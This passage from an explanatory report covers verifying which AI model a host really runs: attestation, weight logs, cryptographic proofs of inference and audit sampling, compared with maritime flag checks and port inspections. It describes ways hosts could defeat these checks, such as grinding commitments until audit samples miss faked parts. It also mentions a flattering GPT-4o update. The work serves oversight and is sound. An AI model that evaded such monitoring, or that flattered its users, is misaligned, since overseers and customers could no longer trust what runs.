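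When the developer is also the host, the customer has no independent reference to test against. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's answers with its own earlier ones, which can reveal that something has changed but can't show that the earlier answers came from the declared model. For that, the customer must rely on the developer's word, an inspector with access to the machines, or hardware-based proof of what is running.

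## Proof from the machine that runs the model

A customer who tests a host's answers never sees the machine that produced them. Some processors can provide evidence from inside the machine by signing a statement about what they have loaded. The equivalent at sea would be a tamper-resistant transponder, bolted to the engine, that broadcasts the number it reads from the engine. Shipping has never had such a device, and an AIS transponder sends whatever identity someone has stored in it, even after being moved to another ship.

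### How remote attestation works

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the processor isolates its own registers and caches and encrypts the machine's memory with a temporary key. The industry calls this confidential computing, and Nvidia offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell chips.

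Suppose a customer wants the 1 September version of Heron 2, Northlight's model in the earlier example, from the host Portway. The customer's software checks Portway's machine in five steps:

1. It sends the machine a new random number, N. The signed statement has to include N, so Portway can't reuse a statement from last week, when the machine may have been running the right model.
2. The machine measures what it has loaded. It hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a running record. This stops Portway from starting a different program and hiding it afterwards.
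3. The chip signs the record together with N, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The chip maker's certificate vouches for the key, so an ordinary computer can't imitate a protected one.
4. The customer's software compares the record with the reference values for the approved server software and for Heron 2. This catches a genuine chip that is running the wrong thing.
5. It encrypts the request with a public key, K, which the signed statement also includes. Only the measured machine has the matching private key, so Portway can't pass the check on one machine and answer the request on another.

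The running record works like this, where R is the record, c the next component and H a hash function:

R ← H(R, H(c))

Software can add to R but can't set it to a chosen value. If Portway loads an unapproved program, every later value of R will be different, and Portway has no practical way to get back to the expected one. The final statement is

σ = Sign(k, H(N, R, K))

This resembles the signature Portway put on its answers, but k now belongs to the chip, and Portway doesn't supply the contents of R.

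The chip can leave hashing the weights to software. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the hardware measures an open-source inference server, which then hashes the weights and adds the result to the evidence. The customer can trust that hash only because the server's code is public and matches the measurement, since a server with secret code could load one model and report the hash of another.

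The table follows the customer's request through some possible substitutions.

| What Portway does | Result |
|---|---|
| Loads a smaller model or an older version | Caught, because the hash differs |
| Loads a 4-bit copy | Caught, unless Northlight has approved that copy's hash |
| Adds fine-tuned weights in a separate file | Caught only if the server hashes every file it loads |
| Changes the system prompt | Caught only if the server measures the prompt |
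| Replaces the weights after the check | Caught only if the server forbids this or measures again |
| Sends the encrypted request to another machine | Caught, because that machine can't decrypt it |
| Shortens the request in a gateway that encrypts it for the customer | Not caught |

The fifth step prevents the trick that hid the tanker Subblic, whose operators used a genuine record that described another ship.

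### Signed weights and public logs

The customer needs a reference value from someone other than Portway. Northlight can sign the hash of Heron 2, which shows that the hash came from Northlight. But Northlight could give different hashes to different customers, or quietly replace last month's hash.

A public log makes both much harder. Northlight adds an entry for each release, and the log's operator builds a Merkle tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value covers the whole log. In a log of about a million entries, the operator can show that Heron 2's entry is present by supplying 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. Customers who have the same final value know they are looking at the same log. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, already runs a log of signatures that developers can use for model files.

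Saved attestations can show what ran in the past. If xAI had logged its releases and kept attestations from its servers, investigators could have worked out which version of Grok produced the sexualised images of late 2025.

*Attestable Audit* proposes running the tests inside a protected machine too, because a logged hash is no evidence that a model is good or safe. The machine would certify that the weights with a certain hash got a certain score, for example on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in text, without revealing the weights. With such a certificate, readers of the LMArena leaderboard could have seen that Meta's score belonged to different weights from the ones they could download.

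Developers can also use attestation to control who runs their weights. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, a customer's machine gets access to confidential weights only after proving that it is running approved software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that a change in a single measurement can change the access decision. Developers could use this to technically enforce a list of licensed hosts, as long as the weights never leaked. But Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

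### Attested services in use

In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a user's own device. Apple records its server software in a public log, and the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Outside researchers can inspect the published software. However, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the service, so the user has to trust Apple at every stage.

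Other services use Nvidia chips with protected Intel or AMD processors. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that Phala, NEAR AI and Venice all advertise attested inference, and that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing private inference. Attested services are still a tiny part of the market. Miller estimates they handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day.

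These companies mainly sell privacy. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider could see customers' data. It plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The same hardware could also identify the model, but only if the signed statement covers the weights. Customers of an "attested" service should therefore ask exactly what the attestation measures.

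Protection seems to slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced throughput from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15%. The first token also took 9% to 16% longer to arrive, an added delay of at most 11 milliseconds. A busy host would care most about the 3%, but a large model spread over many chips might slow down more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that protected CPUs with built-in matrix instructions can be more cost-efficient than protected H100s, so some hosts may not need a GPU.

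Published code protects customers only if someone examines it. Miller knows of just one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a component that NEAR AI and Phala both use. Volunteers do most of the other checking. In November 2026 two attested services disclosed security breaches. One involved a server whose protection had been bypassed, and the other involved a flaw in the protected software.

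### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof can show that a calculation used specific weights, whichever machine performed it, so the customer doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose a host claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, W and X, gives Y. If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, redoing the multiplication the usual way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. Instead, the checker can choose a random row of numbers r and test whether

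(rW)X = rY

This takes about 50 million multiplications, roughly 1,400 times fewer. The arithmetic wraps round at a large prime number p, as a clock wraps round at 12. If Y is wrong, the probability that the two sides still match is at most 1/p, which is less than one in two billion for the prime used in one recent system. Proofs for language models use more elaborate random checks that don't require the customer to have W.

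In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that the model produced each response. The commitment is a short value that ties the provider to one set of weights. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights, so developers could use them for private models.

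The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
- One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds.
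- Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the one previous system to prove this model needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds, but the system works on 24 requests at once, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

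The proofs cover less than a reader might assume from the headline figures. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that by default each proof checks a single token, the one most likely to follow the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the host cuts short still passes.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. Sable took 92.5 seconds and about 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, depending on the model and the length of the text. The proof is larger, at about 135 MiB, and it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's weights, so the current version suits only open-weight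 models.

Both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds slightly differently on different machines. The conversion changes some outputs. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

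Even a 6.8% disagreement rate per token is too high for a host that wants to serve the original model and prove the converted version. If disagreements were independent, the two would produce the same 100-token answer less than once in 1,000 tries. Ordinary answers may be more predictable than the test texts, but the host would probably still have to serve the converted model to everyone. Customers might not mind, since Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

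FlashProve's security also depends on its code. The team proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but that proof doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

### Committing first and checking a sample

A host can do less work by proving only part of the calculation, as long as it doesn't know in advance which part. It first commits to the intermediate values that pass from one layer of the model to the next. The checker then picks some at random, and the host has to show that they follow from the values before them.

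Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, used this method on Llama-2-70B. They divided the model's run into 163 parts, always proved the two that touch the prompt and the answer, and proved three of the other 161 at random. The proof took 1,259 seconds to make and 46 seconds to check. If b of the M optional parts are false and the checker samples s of them, the chance of catching the host is

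1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts from n. With one false part, the chance is 3/161, or about 1.9%. With 80 false parts, it is about 87%. A host that skips half the work will therefore probably fail its first audit, but one that tampers with a single part would face 37 separate audits before its chance of being caught reached 50%.

If the sample depends only on the host's commitment, a dishonest host can make a false commitment, see which parts the checker would choose, and try again until the sample misses the false parts. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on the small model GPT-2. The remedy is to choose the sample using a random number from an outside source, drawn only after someone has recorded the host's commitment.

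*FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher, applies sampling to private models as they normally run, without converting them to whole numbers. The host commits to its number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule as well as its weights, so the proof covers much more of the configuration. But by default, the method accepts a response even if just under half of the computation is wrong.

That threshold is a trade-off with the amount of proving required. If half the computation is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the fault with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a host that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of escaping detection. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in all. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. The 50% threshold should still catch a host that sends a whole request to a cheaper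 model, because then nearly all the computation is wrong. So far, the full method has run only on small models. Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 million parameters, needed 450 seconds of GPU time.

Other schemes provide weaker evidence but require much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the host reveal only the values along a path of artificial neurons through the model. On Llama-2-7B, the host committed to its values in 5.8 milliseconds and the customer checked the revealed ones in about 12 milliseconds. zkLLM, an older system that proves the entire calculation, took 388 seconds. *TensorCommitments* (2026) checks selected layers and adds less than 1% to the host's work on recent Qwen and Gemma models.

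A host could fool such schemes by answering with a cheaper model and then running the real one to produce convincing intermediate values. As *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) notes, the host would then still pay to run the real model. A host that wants to save money therefore has no reason to do this, but one that wants to change the answers still does.

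An auditor with a copy of the weights can use a simpler method from *DiFR*. The host and the auditor agree on the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The auditor then runs the model over the host's answer and checks whether each token is the one the seed should have produced. More than 98% of tokens match exactly when the host is honest, despite small numerical differences between machines. The method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with no extra work for the host. If the host also sent compressed intermediate values, two tokens were enough. But those values alone show only that the model could have processed the text, which the host might have produced some other way.

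The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Model tested | Extra work for the host | What the customer relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Llama 3 8B | 3% to 15% lower throughput | Chip maker, public server code and reference hashes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Published commitment; one token checked by default |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the running time | Published commitment to open weights |
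| Sampled proofs by Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds for one run | A random sample that the host can't predict |
| Shared seed | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B | None | An auditor with the weights and the seed |

Attestation suits everyday use because it is the only method here that covers a whole answer with little extra computing and doesn't need a checker who has the weights. Full proofs suit occasional audits better. If proving an answer takes 50 times as much computing as generating it, proving one answer in every 1,000 would add about 5% to a host's computing bill. The host would have to commit to every answer before learning which one it had to prove.

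### Trust in the chip maker and the developer

Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in the chip maker. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the customer has to rely on the maker's master keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to leaking secrets through signals such as timing. Researchers have also reported physical attacks on this kind of hardware, which matter because the host possesses the machines.

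Attestation also depends on which chips a host uses. A check that worked only on Nvidia's chips would leave out part of Claude's traffic.

Even a perfect chip can report only on what the system measures, and routers and filters often run on other machines. If a router sends a request to an older model, that model's machine can correctly attest to the older version, so the customer's software has to check that it matches the version requested. A filter that rewrites answers after they leave the protected machine is harder to detect, unless the machine signs or encrypts each answer for the customer. Resellers add another weak point. Miller describes a flaw in how Venice's gateway handled encryption keys that four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed.

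Another problem with private models is that only the developer can supply the reference hash or commitment. When the developer is also the host, a match shows that it is running the weights it registered. The check would expose an unannounced update like the one that made GPT-4o flattering, but it wouldn't show that the registered weights are the ones the developer tested or described to the public.

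An outside evaluator could help close this gap. Constantin reports that Anthropic sees this as a use for FlashProve, because evaluators could confirm they are testing the model customers get. The evaluator would publish the commitment alongside its test results, and customers could check that later answers came with proofs for the same commitment.

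## Who may inspect, and why operators comply

Attestation and cryptographic proofs work only if a host agrees to provide them, and a host with something to hide can refuse. The fifth premise of the maritime analogy is that someone has the power to inspect and operators have reason to comply. Navies have a narrow power to board ships at sea, and port officials have a much wider one. But most owners keep their ships' true identities because they would lose business otherwise.

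### The right of visit

On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the authority of its flag state, so a foreign warship can't stop it merely on suspicion of a crime. The right of visit is the most significant exception to this rule, according to *The Right of Visit on the High Seas in a Theoretical Perspective* (2011).

Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship's officers board another ship if they reasonably suspect that it is involved in piracy, the slave trade or unauthorised broadcasting, that it has no nationality, or that it secretly has the same nationality as the warship. Sanctions evasion is not one of these five grounds, so European navies board shadow-fleet tankers on the ground that their flags may be false, which would make them stateless.

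The officers first check the ship's documents, and may examine the ship further if they are still suspicious. A navy that boards an innocent ship owes compensation for any loss or damage, unless the ship did something to justify the suspicion. This discourages boardings on weak evidence. An AI inspection scheme could copy this compensation rule, since honest hosts often fail statistical tests. The right of visit doesn't cover warships or government ships on non-commercial service.

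Lawyers disagree about what a navy may do after it finds that a ship is stateless. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes one theory under which any state may exercise jurisdiction over the ship, and another under which the state needs a connection to it, such as the nationality of the crew or the owner.

A ship's status can also change during a pursuit. In January 2026 US forces seized the tanker Marinera south of Iceland after chasing it for more than two weeks. Guyana had reportedly cancelled the tanker's registration, and during the chase it changed its name from Bella 1 and took a Russian flag. McLaughlin (2026), in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, doubts that the seizure was lawful. A ship may change flag mid-voyage if there is a real change of registry, and under the Saiga ruling other states can't reject a registration over poor supervision. The United States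 might have had a case if the tanker had been using two flags at once, since article 92 lets other states treat such a ship as stateless. It did not develop that argument, though it may have had evidence that it did not publish.

A host could similarly change its declared model name when an audit begins, so an inspector should save a dated copy of the declaration before contacting the host.

### Soufia 1, Midag and Smyrtos

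On 1 December 2026 the EU's naval mission in the western Indian Ocean, Operation Atalanta, boarded the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea. The mission had already gathered information from maritime authorities and the shipping industry, according to EUNAVFOR's *FLAG VERIFICATION BOARDING CONDUCTED BY OPERATION ATALANTA FORCES*. The master cooperated, and a Spanish team inspected and photographed the ship's documents. After further consultation, the mission confirmed that Soufia 1 had no flag.

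The tanker, which was on the EU's sanctions list, then continued its voyage. As gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) points out, article 110 lets a warship verify a ship's nationality but does not automatically authorise it to seize the ship for breaking sanctions. The mission can still pass its findings to officials who decide on sanctions or to the ship's destination port.

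The Midag case ended the same way. Another EU mission, Operation Irini, boarded the tanker in the Mediterranean on 13 November 2026, also under article 110. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports that it had loaded at a Russian oil terminal in May under the name Midas and the flag of Panama. The United States sanctioned it that month for carrying Iranian oil, and it was renamed Midag in July. S&P Global's database had listed its Zimbabwean flag as false since July and showed no liability insurer. The boarding party confirmed that the flag was false, but two days later the tanker was north of Algeria and still heading west.

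When Operation Irini approached the tanker Toa Payoh in August, the master at first refused to cooperate, and Italian sailors boarded from a helicopter, according to *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* (Schuler, 2026).

Britain went further with Smyrtos, which Royal Marines and National Crime Agency officers boarded in the English Channel on 14 June 2026. *MV Smyrtos Case* (Hammond, 2026) reports that the ship was one of 36 sanctioned tankers that Cameroon had removed from its register. The UK government's *UK forces intercept Russian shadow fleet vessel for the first time* describes a two-step legal basis. Article 110 allowed the boarding to verify the flag. Once officials had determined the ship was stateless, Britain could use domestic powers, such as those in its Russia sanctions regulations.

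Official accounts differ on where this happened. The government's statement refers to international waters, but Riviera's *UK intercepts and detains Russian shadow fleet tanker* quotes the defence ministry as saying UK territorial waters. The location matters because article 110 does not apply in territorial waters, where Britain would have had to rely on its powers as a coastal state.

| Ship | Ground for boarding | Finding | What happened next |
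|---|---|---|---|
| Smyrtos, June 2026 | Article 110, after Cameroon had removed the ship from its register | Stateless | Britain held the ship under domestic law and charged the master |
| Midag, November 2026 | Article 110, suspected lack of nationality | False flag | Sailed on |
| Soufia 1, December 2026 | Article 110, suspected lack of nationality | No flag | Sailed on |

Holding a ship can create new problems. *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 3 December the seized tanker Smyrtos was still anchored off the English coast with more than 113,000 tonnes of Russian crude on board. The government had not said who would pay to unload it. Regulators who cut off an AI model could also create problems if hospitals or banks depended on it.

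Prosecutors also have to decide whom to blame. *Indian Captain Ajay Pant's Sanctions Case Hearing Concludes In London* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the master of Smyrtos has pleaded not guilty to a sanctions offence, and that more hearings are due in December and January. Defence lawyers have said the master was an employee with no say in the ship's route or cargo. The Maritime Executive's *UK Court Holds Captain of Shadow Fleet Tanker for Trial* notes that Sweden released several captains because it was hard to prove they knew their papers were false. A reseller of AI models could also claim ignorance if its supplier had misled it. A rule that holds a seller responsible for the model name it advertises, even if it did not know the name was false, would be easier to enforce.

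### Port state control

A ship that enters a foreign port is subject to the authority of the port's country. Under port state control, local inspectors can board the ship, check its certificates and, if they have clear grounds for concern, examine its condition. They can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it. They don't need the flag state's permission or any suspicion that the ship is stateless.

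Regional agreements between port authorities make the system more effective. Under the Paris agreement, which covers most of Europe and Canada, inspectors share their results and can ban ships that have been detained repeatedly. They also inspect ships more often if the flag has a poor record. Even a careful owner therefore loses time to inspections under a lax flag, and so has a reason to choose a better one.

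The system depends on each port being willing to enforce it. Inspectors at the Russian port of Novorossiysk examined the tanker Sun in July 2026 and recorded problems with firefighting equipment, buoys and alarms, but did not detain it. The Maritime Executive's *EU Forces Stop Sixth Tanker in the Mediterranean for Inspection* reports that EU forces boarded it the following month. Operators of shadow-fleet tankers also tend to avoid ports where they expect strict inspections, and some transfer their oil to other ships at sea.

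### Why most owners keep a true identity

Navies rarely board ordinary owners' ships. Owners keep genuine papers because the businesses they depend on ask for them, and because one missing document can prevent them from getting the others.

A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil needs a certificate showing that it has insurance against pollution claims. The flag state normally issues this certificate after the insurer confirms the cover. The insurer expects the ship to have a valid registration and a certificate from a recognised classification society. About 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage has liability cover from a single group of 12 mutual insurers, so an owner they reject has few good alternatives. Banks also want registrations to be valid, because they record their mortgages in the ship register. If the registration is false, a bank may struggle to enforce its claim to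 the ship.

Insurers and banks check a ship's identity to protect themselves, so they do it even when no government is monitoring them. An insurer doesn't want to pay for an accident on a ship it never assessed, and a bank doesn't want to lend against a ship the borrower doesn't own.

Owners can avoid this pressure by finding other customers and insurers. Sanctions give a rough idea of how strong the pressure is, since they also cut ships off from mainstream services. Schuler's report on Smyrtos gives a British government estimate that sanctions by Britain and its partners have forced about 200 shadow-fleet ships to stop trading or anchor. Tankers that Britain sanctioned loaded 28% less oil in the following year. But sanctioned tankers carried 69% of Russia's seaborne crude exports in October 2026.

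A simple condition describes the choice for an operator who cares only about money. Cheating is unprofitable if

p × L > G

where G is the gain from cheating, p is the chance of getting caught and L is the resulting loss. Suppose Portway, the host in the earlier example, saves $20,000 a month by sending some requests for Heron 2 to a cheaper model. A monthly audit has an 80% chance of catching it. If the only penalty is a refund of the $20,000, the expected loss is $16,000 and cheating still pays. If Portway would also lose a marketplace listing worth $200,000, any chance of detection above about 9% is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

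These figures are made up, but they show that a better test may achieve little if failing it has no serious consequences. L is also small for a company that can close and reopen under a new name.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under articles 91 to 93, the Commission can take several steps:

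1. It can demand documents and information from the model's provider.
2. If the information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code.
3. It can require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or order its withdrawal.

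The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The EU can also fine providers for refusing access or giving misleading information.

On paper, the Commission is much better placed than the crew who boarded Soufia 1, because it can act on what it finds. But its powers only partly cover the model that is actually deployed.

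API access alone does not solve the problem, because a provider could connect officials to a different copy from the one that customers use. Officials could check for this by also buying access through an ordinary account and comparing the answers. They could also ask for the hash of the weights on both sets of servers, along with the deployment records. The power to request information seems broad enough for this, but the Act does not require providers to keep attestations that would confirm their reply.

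Configuration is also difficult to inspect, because the rules for general-purpose models cover the model itself, while a system prompt or filter belongs to the system built around it. The Commission could examine a developer's own chatbot more fully than another company's product, because its AI Office supervises both the model and the system when the same company develops both.

The largest gap is hosts unrelated to the model's developer. Portway does not become the provider of Heron 2 merely by running it. The Commission could question Northlight, which developed the model, but Northlight may not know what is on Portway's machines. A customer who suspected Portway would probably have to rely on contract or consumer protection law.

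### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies by agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

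OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Bank examiners are an imperfect comparison because the law gives them the right to be in the bank, so the bank can't send them away. AI evaluators are there because the companies invited them, and they have no power to stop a release.

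These evaluators are still better placed than any customer to check that the deployed model is the one they tested. They could record the hash of the tested weights and ask to see the hash of the weights on the servers that handle customer requests. They could then buy access through an ordinary account and check that the answers are consistent with those of the tested model. They would also need to compare the system prompt, filters and routing rules to cover the whole configuration.

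Access to a model for testing may not include access to those servers. Many employees of an AI company probably can't inspect them either. At OpenAI, an evaluator could inspect them only if the agreed scope covered it. Even with full access, a few people could make only occasional checks, and they would not see what an outside reseller was running.

The limits on publication should matter less for this task than for a report on a model's dangers. A statement that the tested weights matched the deployed weights on a certain date would reveal almost nothing confidential. Delay could do more damage, because the company might replace the model before the statement appeared. Evaluators could avoid delays by agreeing in advance to publish a short, dated result after every check.

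### What could serve as a port

Port inspections work because ships have to enter port to do business, and officials there can board and detain them. No part of the AI market gives inspectors quite the same access and power.

Cloud companies come close when a host rents their machines. They control the hardware and can suspend customers, so they could require attestation as a condition of service. But they normally promise to keep customers' workloads private, and the largest also sell AI models, so they would be inspecting their competitors. A host that owns its chips would avoid the check.

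Marketplaces such as OpenRouter can mix test prompts with real customers' requests, so a host would find it hard to identify the tests. They can also remove a host that fails. For an open-weight model, the requests for a daily API-TAIL audit of one endpoint would cost under $60 a year, not counting the computing needed to score the answers. But a marketplace that earns a share of each sale may be reluctant to remove a popular host, much as ship registries are reluctant to lose owners' fees.

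App stores are weaker checkpoints. A store can review an app before release, but the model usually runs on a remote server, where the developer can replace it after the review without changing the app. The store could require developers to declare which model each app uses and could remove apps for false declarations, but it would need someone else to test whether the declarations are true.

A government buying AI services can ask for much more. Its contract could specify the version, precision and permitted configuration changes, give auditors access to the servers, and let the buyer withhold payment if the attestation doesn't match. This would directly protect only the government's own deployment. Other customers would benefit if the supplier found it cheaper to run the same verified service for everyone.

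Insurers have leverage over tanker owners partly because the law requires tankers to be insured. AI hosts face no comparable general requirement, so a host that dislikes an insurer's conditions can usually go without insurance. Insurers may have more influence over the host's customers. An insurer that covers a hospital against an AI system's mistakes has good reason to ask whether the hospital is using the model the insurer assessed, and could refuse a claim if it isn't.

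### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to put pressure on countries that supervise AI poorly. The proposal borrows from the IMO, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It would work as follows:

1. States create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
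2. The organisation certifies jurisdictions that meet the standards. It does not certify companies or individual models.
3. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions.
4. They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. A state could have to adopt both trade rules to receive its own certificate.

Each government would remain responsible for inspecting its own companies. The trade rules would serve the same purpose as port state control by making access to foreign markets depend on proper supervision at home. The IMO audits its member states but can't close ports to the ships of a state that does badly in an audit.

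A country could pass good laws to get its certificate and then fail to enforce them, as some flag states do. Regular audits would help, and losing the certificate would harm far more of a country's economy than losing a ship register. But the organisation might be reluctant to impose such a large penalty, especially on the United States or China.

The import ban may also be difficult to apply. A customs officer can't see whether a company used AI to design a car part, let alone which model it used or where that model was developed. To enforce the ban strictly, officials would first need a way to verify the model. They could start with AI services and the largest developers, whose location is easier to establish, and make importers legally responsible for their declarations. This would leave out many ordinary goods but be much more practical.

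Trade restrictions also work less well if there is a large market outside the agreement. Russia still finds buyers for oil from sanctioned tankers, and uncertified AI developers could sell to one another's countries. The export controls that Trager and colleagues propose could add pressure because few companies make the most advanced chips. That pressure would weaken if uncertified countries learned to make good chips, and the controls would do little about open-weight models people had already downloaded.

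A certificate would not show a customer which model Portway was running, and its value for verification would depend on the standards behind it. If those standards required each state to give inspectors access to hosts' servers and to punish hosts that used false model names, certification could extend inspection to hosts like Portway that the EU's rules for model providers do not reach. If they covered only the developers of the most advanced models, a country could keep its certificate while its hosts sold cheap models under the names of expensive ones.
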